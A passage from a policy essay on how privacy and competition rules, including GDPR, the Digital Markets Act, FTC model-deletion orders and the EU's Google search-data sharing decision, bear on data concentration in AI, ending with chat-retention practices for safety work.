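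Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight of them by trying to remove either news articles or the Harry Potter books from language models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it, but only one avoided severe leakage about whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly for large or repeated removals.

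Information may also remain in a model after it stops appearing in answers. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models after unlearning by storing their parameters with less numerical precision, a common way to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed before this change and 83% after it. Newer methods may do better, but a regulator would need tests like these before accepting unlearning as a substitute for deletion.

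Even if a model could forget facts perfectly, that would do little about concentration. Suppose a company trained a model on a billion private messages and then made it unlearn every name, address and secret in them. That could protect the people who wrote them, but the model might still write better dialogue because of the messages, and that improvement is the competitive advantage. To remove the advantage, the company would have to retrain the model without the messages.

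### Proportionality and deterrence

Destroying a whole model is easiest to justify when most of its training data were unlawful, as with a facial recognition model built from one app's photos. It is much harder to justify for a general-purpose model in which the disputed data make up a thousandth of the text. Removing that text would barely change the model's performance, but destroying the model would waste what it learned from lawful sources and disrupt customers who rely on it. The EDPB considers that regulators may order a model erased where this is proportionate, which raises the same difficulty.

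A regulator could choose a less drastic remedy, such as barring the company from using the data in its next model, setting a date for withdrawing the current one, or making the company pay what the data were worth. These remedies would be easier to defend in court, but they would let the company keep its lead for longer. The four FTC cases give little guidance, because three companies settled and Cambridge Analytica didn't contest its case.

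Large companies can also be made to delete models. In 2023, Ring, the doorbell camera company owned by Amazon, had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. But the FTC's settlement over children's Alexa recordings, reached the same day, didn't require Amazon to destroy the models behind Alexa. Amazon instead agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and stop using deleted recordings to improve its products.

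The threat of a deletion order probably matters most to companies that depend on a single model. A start-up that loses its only product may not survive long enough to train another, and investors know this. A large developer replaces its models every few months, can pay for a long legal fight and usually has a successor in training before an investigation ends. It also has far more to lose if an order reaches its best current model, so even a small chance of that could make it keep better records or leave a legally risky archive out of its training data. But the developer has to believe the FTC would issue such an order, and the FTC has not yet shown that it would destroy a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

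## Can rules aimed at the largest platforms reach AI training?

The GDPR applies the same principles to a start-up and to Google. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law, binds only gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the European Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. The DMA is partly meant to address the advantage gatekeepers get from having so much personal data.

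A gatekeeper-only rule is designed to burden large firms more than their rivals. Only the Commission enforces the DMA, so a gatekeeper can't change who investigates it by choosing Dublin as its European base. But the DMA applies only to companies the Commission has designated. The seven it had designated by 2024 did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Act's list of covered services includes search engines, social networks and virtual assistants but has no separate entry for chatbots.

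Two kinds of rule in the DMA could affect AI. One stops a gatekeeper from pooling data across its services without consent, and the other makes it share data with rivals.

### From Facebook accounts to Article 5(2)

The rule against pooling began with a German case. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Facebook had abused its dominant position. Facebook's terms required users to let it collect their data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites and attach the data to their Facebook accounts. The authority let each service keep its own data, but required Facebook to get voluntary consent before combining the data. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, called this an internal divestiture of Facebook's data.

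The authority had used a breach of privacy law as evidence of an abuse of market power, and Facebook disputed its power to do so. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that a competition authority may examine GDPR compliance when necessary to establish an abuse, provided it cooperates with the privacy regulators. The Court also held that users must be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside the platform, and that Facebook couldn't rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising without consent. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance makes it harder to show that users agreed freely.

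EU legislators hadn't waited for this judgment. They adopted the DMA in 2022, and its Article 5(2) turned the German remedy into a general rule that needs no proof of abuse. Without the user's consent, a gatekeeper may not:

- use data about people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to provide advertising, where those sites and apps use the gatekeeper's services;
- combine personal data from a designated service with personal data from its other services or from third parties;
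- cross-use personal data from a designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse;
- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data.

In draft guidelines published in October 2025, the EDPB and European Commission explain that gatekeepers can't justify any of these practices by legitimate interest or by a contract with the user. Apart from consent, the only grounds left are complying with a legal obligation, protecting someone's vital interests and performing a public task, which rarely apply to a commercial company.

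The standard for consent is also strict. A gatekeeper has to ask separately for each purpose and make refusing as easy as accepting. It must offer people who refuse an equivalent but less personalised service, and wait a year before asking them again. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching Article 5(2). It held that when a service is free for people who consent, the alternative should in principle be free too.

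### Is a training set a "combination"?

If Article 5(2) covers AI training, Meta needs opt-in consent to train one model on Facebook and Instagram posts together. The Cologne court that let Meta train on public posts in May 2025 also considered this and found no breach. It held that Meta wasn't combining data in the DMA's sense, because it didn't link a particular person's Facebook posts with that person's Instagram posts. Meta was putting partly de-identified fragments from both services into one large training set. The judges acknowledged that there was no case law on the point and that urgent proceedings left no time for the consultation with the Commission that the DMA envisages.

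This reading fits the rule's history, since the Bundeskartellamt objected to Facebook attaching outside data to individual accounts. It also fits the remedy, a "less personalised" alternative, which makes sense for someone who refuses to let Meta merge two profiles but much less for someone who refuses AI training. Leaving a person's posts out of the training set doesn't make a chatbot any less personalised to them.

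Critics of the ruling, including the competition law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, read the provision more broadly. Article 5(2) refers to combining personal data from one service with personal data from another, and doesn't require both to concern the same person. Its purpose is to stop gatekeepers from raising barriers to entry by accumulating data, and a pooled training set could raise those barriers even if nobody can match the posts to accounts. Removing names doesn't exempt the posts either, because the Cologne court itself accepted that nobody could reliably anonymise so much material.

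The draft guidelines support both sides. The chapter on Article 5(2) doesn't mention AI training, and its examples of combining data involve gathering one user's interests or behaviour from several services to personalise what that user sees. But the chapter also lists "service development" as a distinct purpose for which a gatekeeper needs separate consent to combine or cross-use data, and training a model is plainly a way to develop a service. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists combining user data for AI training among the issues the guidelines directly affect.

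The ban on cross-use may support a stronger challenge than the ban on combining, because it can apply to data from a single source. If Meta trained a model only on Instagram posts and then offered it in a stand-alone chatbot app, it would arguably be using Instagram data in a separate service. The guidelines allow cross-use without consent between services that have a close functional connection, such as a shop and its payment system, but only for data strictly necessary to that connection. An assistant inside Instagram might qualify, but it would be difficult to argue that ten years of posts are strictly necessary to the connection.

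Even the broad reading would leave gaps. Under the guidelines, Article 5(2) doesn't cover data that a service gets directly from its own users, as long as the gatekeeper doesn't process that data together with data from any other source. Google could therefore train Gemini on Gemini chats alone without asking for consent under the DMA, though it would still need a legal ground under the GDPR.

The Digital Omnibus makes this dispute more important. One provision, which the Commission proposed as Article 88c and the Council restored in October, would confirm legitimate interest as a GDPR ground for AI development, but the DMA excludes that ground for anything Article 5(2) covers. If the broad reading prevailed and the final law kept the June draft's exception for cases where another law requires consent, start-ups could train under legitimate interest while gatekeepers would have to ask their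 users before pooling data. This is close to the asymmetric rule that advocates of limiting concentration want, and it would require a court ruling or a clear guideline rather than a new law.

The guideline may come first. The European Commission's March notice, *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026), reported more than 100 responses to the draft and said the final version would come in the last quarter of 2026. That version had not appeared by early December.

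### Making Google share its search data

Article 6(11) of the DMA takes the opposite approach. A gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give rival search engines access to data on what people search for, which results they see, how those results rank and which ones they click. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the gatekeeper must anonymise the personal data. In Europe this applies to Google, which has had more than 90% of the search market for decades.

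Google's first attempt to comply, in March 2024, attracted almost no buyers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of about 30 billion rows that Google released every quarter, one quarter late, so the data were 4.5 months old on average. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

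On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision that specifies in detail what data Google must share. According to the Commission's summary, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, one reason for the decision was to keep Google's advantage in search from extending to its chatbots. AI chatbots that offer search can therefore apply for the data, which Google had tried to prevent.

| | Google's dataset from 2024 | Commission's measures of 2026 |
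|---|---|---|
| Test for including a query | At least 30 people typed the identical text | No rare terms or unusual length, and at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language |
| Location | Country | Smaller regions, if enough users share them |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer search |

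Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, but not for what the data are worth to a competitor. Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. They also need two years of operation there or, if they are younger, more than €50 million in investment. An independent auditor has to approve their safeguards before they receive any data, and again at least once a year.

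These conditions may exclude some of the companies that need the data most. *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, an article on the competition blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, objects that the conditions could shut out technically excellent start-ups with little capital. It adds that cost-based pricing gives Google almost no income from sharing and therefore a strong incentive to delay. In *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, Rijo (2026) reports the search engine's complaint that rivals have to pass audits while nobody outside Google checks the company's figures on costs and filtering.

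Google is due to finalise its price by January 2027, so rivals can't expect data before then. They may wait longer, because Google challenged the order in the EU's courts on 29 September, warning of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google cited privacy risks and asked for a suspension. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on that request yet.

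### What anonymisation protects, and what it removes

The conflict with privacy is real, although Google has an obvious commercial interest in raising privacy objections. Someone who searches Google for a symptom doesn't expect the query to reach a dozen other companies. Data minimization is meant to reduce the number of organisations that hold such data, but a sharing order increases it. In *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, Bologa (2026) sees a conflict between Europe's attempts to open technology markets and its privacy protections.

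Anonymisation is supposed to resolve this, since the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. The Commission's method has three main steps. Google first removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and similar details, so that a recipient can't easily tell which queries came from the same person. It then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. Finally, it makes the remaining details vaguer until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 members.

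The Commission's threshold of 1,000 and Google's threshold of 30 apply to different counts. Google counted how many people had typed the same words. If only twelve people had asked how to get candle wax out of a church carpet, Google left the query out. The Commission counts how many people share the searcher's general characteristics, and it keeps the same query because all its words are common. The new dataset should therefore be much more useful, even though 1,000 looks much stricter than 30.

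It is also the method's main weakness. A query made entirely of ordinary words can still be unique, as *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out, and could describe an event that only one family would recognise. *Rolling with the Punches*, an earlier article on the same Wolters Kluwer blog, called the change of method a meaningful technical improvement but warned that vulnerabilities remained.

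The Commission tightened its plan after consulting on a draft in April. The draft had set the minimum group at 50 people and included exact timestamps. The final version leaves out the timestamps because researchers once identified people in a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset by matching the dates of their film ratings with public reviews. It also limits any linked series of searches to three. In 2006, journalists identified users of AOL, an internet provider, by reading long sequences of their searches.

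Each of these protections makes the data less useful. Recipients won't see how someone refines a search over half an hour, or exactly how long they looked at a result. The deletion of rare terms is probably the recipients' biggest loss. A small search engine already gets plenty of weather searches, but few for an obscure machine part or a village plumber. Google's lead is probably largest on rare searches, which are also the hardest to anonymise.

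Contracts are meant to deal with the risk that remains. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment and may not link them with other datasets or try to identify anyone. In a May letter to the Commission, EDPB chair Talus (2026) conveyed the Board's view that such terms can reduce residual risk but can't replace technical changes to the data. The Board also warned that the method might not amount to anonymisation under the GDPR in other circumstances, so a company can't assume it could share chat logs the same way.

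The anonymisation also protects only the person who searches. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to hide who searched but can leave Mbappé's name in the data. Information about people named in queries is still personal data under the GDPR, so each recipient is legally responsible for it and has to minimise its use.

The most important limit for AI developers is on what recipients may use the data for. They may use it to improve search, including the retrieval systems that chatbots use to find recent information, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The EDPB had initially understood that recipients could train any AI model on the dataset, and its May comments noted that including chatbots would affect how widely companies reused the data and how someone might identify users. The ban on training lowers those risks. It also means Europe's main data-sharing order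 can help a rival's chatbot look things up but can't make the underlying model more capable.

### The US order against Google

A US court has ordered similar sharing as a remedy for past conduct. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users interact with results. He excluded advertising data and required privacy safeguards before Google shares any user data. Companies that make AI chatbots can qualify as competitors.

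Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the data sharing, and the government also appealed in February. After the EU's July decision, *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* still described the US courts as working to impose such remedies.

The US order also did not ban Google from paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre that commented on the EU's draft measures, drew on an earlier analysis by its own Alissa Cooper of what data sharing could achieve without such a ban. Google can keep paying for the default position, which brings in most of its user data, so a rival would receive part of Google's existing data while Google went on collecting more.

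### Letting users move their own data

Data portability avoids much of the privacy conflict by leaving the decision to each user. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people get a machine-readable copy of the data they gave a company and send it to another company. But it applies only where the first company processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract, not legitimate interest.

Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further by requiring gatekeepers to give users, or companies they authorise, continuous, real-time access to the data that users provide or generate on a designated service, free of charge. Someone could connect years of Google searches to a rival's assistant, which could then tailor its answers to their habits from the first day. This addresses one of the reasons people stay with a product, but it does less for training, because a company trains on the data of millions of people and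 a rival would have to persuade each of them to transfer their data.

The transferred files also contain other people's data. An inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to the move, and the draft guidelines treat this as one of the main difficulties of portability. The Irish regulator's statement of 4 December adds to the difficulty, because if training on private messages reached through an AI agent breaks the GDPR, training on the same messages after a portability request probably does too. In that case, the rival could use the inbox to help the person who moved it, but not to improve its model for everyone.

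### Which remedy narrows the gap?

Sharing has an advantage over a consent rule because extra data helps most when a company has little. Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 units of user data, a rival has 5, and they are otherwise identical. Suppose also that user data improves a model as text does under the corrected scaling law, so the loss due to limited data is proportional to 1/D^0.366, where D is the amount of data.

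| Rule | Gatekeeper's data | Rival's data | Gap in loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 100% |
| Consent, and four fifths of users refuse | 20 | 5 | 60% |
| Gatekeeper shares a fifth of its data | 100 | 25 | 33% |

In this example, sharing a fifth of the gatekeeper's data narrows the gap more than the consent rule does by taking away four fifths. Sharing also improves the rival's model instead of making the gatekeeper's worse. Anonymisation would have to remove about two thirds of the shared data's value before the two rules had the same effect. Google's 2024 dataset may well have lost more than that, but the new one might not. These results depend on the assumed curve, which outsiders can't check for chat logs or clicks.

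The existing rules do much less. Since recipients can't train general-purpose models on the shared search data, the rival in the example would still have 5 units for that purpose. Article 5(2) would reduce the gatekeeper's 100 only if courts rejected the Cologne reading, and even then the gatekeeper could train separately on the data each service collects. Neither rule currently narrows the gap much for general-purpose training, though the sharing order could narrow it noticeably for search if it survives Google's challenge.

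The order may also help companies that already have many users. OpenAI could easily meet the thresholds for size and investment, though Google may charge a higher margin to recipients that reach gatekeeper scale. OpenAI could then use Google's search data to improve ChatGPT's search while training its models on its own users' chats. A small developer of open-weight models that has no search product would get neither kind of data.

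## Do privacy rules weaken large firms or strengthen them?

Economists have mostly found that the GDPR was harder on small companies than on large ones. These findings suggest that data minimization may not limit concentration, but their relevance to AI is limited. Much of the evidence is about websites, apps and advertising soon after the law took effect in May 2018, and hardly any is about a large company losing the use of its own users' data.

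A privacy law can change the balance between large and small companies in three ways:

- It adds compliance costs, such as lawyers, records and security, which are easier to bear with more revenue.
- It makes third-party data, meaning personal data that one company gets from another, riskier to buy or share.
- It restricts what a company may do with first-party data from its own users.

The argument that data minimization limits concentration depends on the rules restricting first-party data, because large platforms have far more of it to lose than start-ups do.

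### Why consent rules may favour large firms

Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, modelled what happens when a law makes companies ask for consent. Agreeing takes each user a little time and causes a little worry, whichever company is asking. A user who agrees to a company offering email, maps and video gets all three services, while one who agrees to a start-up with a single service gets only that. The rule burdens every firm, but it does the most harm to small and new ones.

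The problem is worst where services are free, because a start-up funded by advertising can't cut its price to make up for the extra trouble, as one that charges for its product could. The large company's advantage also depends on one consent covering many services, so it would shrink if the company had to ask separately for each use of the data.

Gal and Aviv, in *The competitive effects of the GDPR*, focus more on trade in data and argue that the law makes data markets more concentrated and entrenches companies that are already strong. They also argue that it limits sharing between companies that collect different data, so nobody learns what the combined data would have revealed. A company that buys data has to trust that the seller collected it lawfully, whereas a company that collects data from its own users can check. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal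 analysis, similarly predicts that companies will bring their use of data in-house and that those with direct customer relationships will gain relative to third-party advertising firms.

### Websites that dropped their smaller suppliers

A typical website uses a dozen or more outside suppliers to sell its advertising, count its visitors or host its videos. Most of these suppliers receive some personal data about visitors, so the GDPR gave website owners a reason to use fewer. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after the law took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

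To see who lost, the study used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and American regulators then called any market above that level highly concentrated. The study defined a supplier's share as its share of all the links between websites and suppliers. The index rose from 146 to 171, an increase of 17%.

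Both scores are low, partly because the index counts each of Google's products as a separate supplier. Google's combined share of the links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%. Google's advertising platform did lose customers, falling from 62.8% of sites to 57.2%, but its rivals lost proportionally more.

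Concentration also rose more among suppliers that probably used personal data (19%) than among the others (6%). Consent notices don't seem to have been the reason, since the index rose by 25 points both among sites with a consent tool and among sites without one. This doesn't refute Campbell and colleagues' model, because hardly any site named its suppliers in its notice, so users had little chance to favour familiar names. Website owners chose the large suppliers, perhaps because they had better products or seemed legally safer.

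By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures, because the industry changes quickly and they had no good comparison group of websites unaffected by the law. They also couldn't observe prices, so the study shows a change in market shares but not whether Google used its stronger position.

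Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a much smaller change. Google's overall share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and the concentration index rose by 1.7%. Google gained 1.4 points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising but lost 1.1 in video players. The method may partly explain the smaller figures, because the crawler ran in California and loaded the version of each site shown to American visitors. The sample also included many more small sites, and the estimates cover six months rather than a week. Peukert and colleagues warn that other events at the time could have contributed to the changes.

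Together, the two studies make a fairly good case that the GDPR helped Google relative to other suppliers, modestly and perhaps briefly. But the change was in the flow of data between companies. A small advertising firm that loses a website also loses data on that site's visitors, while Google still has data on everyone who uses its search engine.

### Apps, cloud storage and start-up funding

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger and more lasting effects in a market with many very small producers. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

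Few people had used the apps that disappeared. The missing new apps probably mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

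Their survey of 650 German developers supports the compliance-cost explanation. Of those who answered, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, one in seven had withdrawn an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The main weakness is again the lack of a comparison group, since an app sold worldwide has to comply wherever its developer lives. The number of new apps had already begun to fall before May 2018, on both Apple's and Google's stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but a general slowdown in the app business would produce a similar decline.

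*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar US companies in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the US companies.

The February 2026 revision of the paper estimates that the law acted like a 22% increase in the cost of data. The increase was about 29% for the smallest fifth of companies and 14% for the largest. The law raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data are a small part of most companies' spending. An AI developer presumably spends a larger share of its budget on data, so its costs could rise by more.

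This is probably the closest any of the main studies comes to measuring the loss of first-party data, because a company's cloud storage includes its own customer records. But Demirer and colleagues left out multinational companies to keep the comparison clean, and that excluded the companies people worry about in AI. The pattern by size suggests that the cost increase would be even smaller for Google or Meta, but this extrapolates from companies that don't run a social network. It also concerns the cost per unit of data, not the advantage of having a huge archive.

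Data on profits also show an advantage for larger firms. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by their exposure to EU markets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a later version of this work, which found that technology firms' profits fell by about 2.1% while their sales held up, and that smaller firms were hit harder. It adds that such studies don't measure the privacy people gained, because company accounts don't record it.

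Start-ups also found it harder to raise money. INFORMS, a publisher of management research, reports a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman in which the monthly number of venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US in the law's first year. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU, especially with newer and data-related ventures. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment*, American-led deals fell by 20.6% and the amounts invested fell by 13.2%. A revised version of the transatlantic paper by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) adds that American investors became less likely to lead a funding round or to be the only investor.

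This matters for Europe's chances of having its own AI companies, but it is weaker evidence about concentration worldwide, because an investor who chooses a start-up in San Francisco over one in Berlin is still funding a challenger to Google. The investment data also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

There is little research on AI itself. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, used the announcement of the GDPR to study AI innovation, and argue that it was lower in the countries the law affected. Even if they are right, a comparison of countries can't show whether large or small companies lost more. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, claims in *GDPR and constraints for AI startups* that the law has made AI start-ups move resources into compliance and even delete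 valuable training data, with smaller ones suffering most. The loss of training data is relevant to AI capability, but evidence about start-ups alone can't show that they lost more than the platforms did.

### When some users refuse

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) is the most useful study of what happens to a prediction algorithm when people opt out. It uses data from a company that works with many online travel agencies. The company predicts whether a visitor is about to buy from the agency, and shows competitors' advertisements to visitors who probably aren't.

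After the GDPR took effect, the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers in affected countries, relative to countries outside the law. The remaining consumers were 8% easier to track over time, and advertisers gradually bid more for them. The company's advertising revenue probably fell somewhat, but the fall wasn't statistically significant, and its algorithm didn't become significantly worse at telling buyers from non-buyers.

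Aridor and colleagues think this is mainly because of who opted out. Before the law, privacy-conscious people often deleted their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so each of them appeared in the data as several different people who never bought anything. When they opted out instead, these misleading records disappeared.

AI training has no exact equivalent. A language model doesn't need to recognise the same person twice, so a refusal to share data removes ordinary text from the training set rather than clutter. But the study and the scaling laws for text both imply that a company can lose an eighth of its records without losing an eighth of its predictive ability. The study covers a single third-party company, and many websites weren't fully complying with the law at the time.

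### What carries over to AI

Compliance costs should matter less for companies building leading AI models than they did for app developers. A developer working alone may give up if a lawyer costs more than the app earns, but a company building a leading model needs hundreds of millions of dollars for chips and staff anyway. Abbott and Marar report that by March 2024 Cohere had raised $435 million and Mistral $553 million, so a legal bill of $5 million would be about 1% of either sum. The same bill could easily stop a small company that adapts an open-weight model for dentists.

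How the websites behaved in 2018 may be a better guide to the market for AI services. A bank that gives a chatbot access to its customers' files has to worry about whether the chatbot company complies with privacy rules, and may choose Microsoft over an unknown start-up for that reason alone. The start-up would then get neither the bank's money nor any feedback from its staff. This is a guess by analogy with the websites, which made a similar kind of choice that favoured Google.

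The analogy is weaker for training data. A small advertising firm could see a website's visitors only with the website's permission, whereas an AI start-up can scrape text without having any users. Abbott and Marar warn that GDPR-like laws treating user data as the user's property would raise the cost of entering the AI market. Their concern is reasonable for rules that cover scraped text, but much less convincing for rules about private messages, which a new developer doesn't have.

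### The same rule for a start-up and a platform

If a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million and a platform with $100 billion each spend $5 million on complying with a privacy law, the cost is 25% of the start-up's revenue and 0.005% of the platform's. In practice, larger firms spend more on compliance. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. At those amounts, the start-up would still spend 8.5% of its revenue and the platform only 0.07%.

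The effect on data is less obvious. Suppose, as in the earlier example about sharing data, that the platform has 100 units of user data, the start-up has 5, and the corrected scaling law applies. Suppose also that the privacy law lets users refuse consent, and that the same share of each company's users do so. SIEPR's *Balancing act*, a Stanford policy brief, estimates that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users withheld consent after the GDPR, so a refusal rate of a tenth would be near the top of that range. Four fifths might refuse if companies had to ask clearly and couldn't nag.

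The table shows the gap between the two companies' losses under the law as a percentage of the gap without it. In the last column, each company also has 100 units of scraped text, which is as useful as user data but which the law does not restrict.

| Share of users who refuse | User data only | User data and scraped text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One tenth | 104% | 94% |
| Four fifths | 180% | 30% |

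If the companies have only user data, an equal refusal rate helps the platform. It still has 20 times as much data as the start-up, but losing the same share does more damage to a company with little data. If they also train on scraped text, an equal refusal rate helps the start-up instead, because user data make up half of the platform's training data and only about 5% of the start-up's. A total ban on training with user data would close the gap between them.

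Assuming equal refusal rates is generous, because in the model of Campbell and colleagues, people are more willing to agree when a company offers more services. If a tenth of the platform's users refused and the start-up got no consent, the gap would be about 1% wider than without the law, even with the scraped text. The law would also help the platform if people could remove scraped text at the same rate as user data, because both companies would again lose an equal share of everything.

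A minimization rule is most likely to help new companies if it keeps a lot of user data out of training but leaves public text available. Maryland's Act partly does this, while the GDPR's effect depends on how regulators treat each kind of data.

### Is weak enforcement to blame?

Supporters of strict privacy law can reply that the GDPR helped Google because regulators didn't enforce it against Google. The AI Now Institute's complaint that the law's principles are underenforced fits this view, and Johnson and colleagues describe much supporting evidence. The European Commission acknowledged weak enforcement in the law's first year. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national regulators said they didn't have enough staff, money or technology. Many websites made it easier to agree than to refuse, and some loaded cookies before the user had answered. Regulators imposed no precedent-setting fines on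 the industry until December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

Prasad wrote in the 2020 commentary *GDPR Two Years Later* that the GDPR does not restrict data sharing inside a company once the user has given initial consent, and that Google had gained a great deal as a result. This is wrong about the law, because purpose limitation applies inside a company too, but it may be a fair description of what companies did. If companies obey the rules on sharing data with each other but ignore the rules on reusing their own, the law will favour whichever company owns the most services.

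The timing of the changes in 2018 is some evidence against this reply. Concentration among website suppliers was highest just after the law took effect, when website owners had most reason to fear fines, and it fell over the following months as regulators issued no fines. It lasted longest in advertising, the category that regulators criticised most. This suggests that greater fear of enforcement could increase concentration. But website owners feared being fined for passing data to outside suppliers. Enforcement against Google's internal use of data could have the opposite effect, and the studies of 2018 can't rule that out because there was almost no such enforcement to observe.

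The French regulator fined Google another €150 million in January 2022 and fined Facebook €60 million. Researchers could help settle the question by repeating the website study around both dates and comparing France with its neighbours. If the reply is right, Google's share in France should have fallen relative to its share elsewhere. If its share rose, even enforcement against the largest companies may push customers towards them.

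For AI, Meta's eleven-month pause in training on Europeans' public posts offers a better test. Nearly all Finnish speakers live in the EU, while very few Japanese speakers do. If the posts give Meta an advantage, its models should have fallen behind its rivals' in Finnish during the pause and caught up after it ended in May 2025, with no similar pattern in Japanese. Finding this would be strong evidence that first-party data matter, because it would show an advantage even from public posts, which are less exclusive than private messages. If no pattern appeared, the value of the private messages would still be unknown.

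## Do these rules help or hinder AI safety work?

Companies also use stored chats and logs to find out how people misuse their AI systems and what the systems do during long tasks. A strict limit on keeping data could therefore reduce the data available for safety work as well as for training. Five kinds of safety work often depend on data about people.

| Task | Who holds the data | What the GDPR permits |
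|---|---|---|
| Spotting misuse in chats | The company that runs the chatbot | Monitoring for a stated safety purpose, for as long as that purpose needs |
| Investigating incidents | The developer, sometimes with a testing partner | Keeping evidence; test logs without personal data fall outside the law |
| Testing for bias | Whoever builds or uses the system | Ordinary data where necessary, special category data only under an exception |
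| Studying effects on users | The company that runs the chatbot | Research with safeguards |
| Auditing training data | The developer, or anyone if the dataset is public | Inspection, as long as someone may still keep the data |

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but Article 5 lets a company keep data that identify people only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 lets people demand erasure, with exceptions for legal claims, legal duties and some research. A company with a good safety reason can therefore keep a suspicious chat after the user deletes it. It would have much more trouble justifying an archive of every chat in case one matters.

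### How long companies keep chats

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Anthropic has the same 30-day limit for deleted chats but keeps flagged ones much longer.

| Kind of chat | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
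|---|---|---|
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Not deleted, and the consumer allows training | Until the user deletes it | Up to five years |
| Flagged for breaking the usage policy | Longer if security requires it | Up to two years, and safety scores up to seven |
| From a business with a zero-retention contract | Not stored | Not stored, except with the Fable and Mythos models |

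Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept inputs and outputs from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero-retention contracts. It already kept consumer chats for safety purposes, so the change mostly affected business customers. Companies had negotiated the zero-retention contracts to protect their own secrets, and privacy law had little to do with them.

The five-year retention period is harder to justify as a safety measure. Anthropic cited both model development and safety improvements as reasons for it, but it applies only to people who let Anthropic train on their chats. People who refuse are no less likely to misuse the model, so the length of the period probably has more to do with training than with monitoring.

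### The New York Times order

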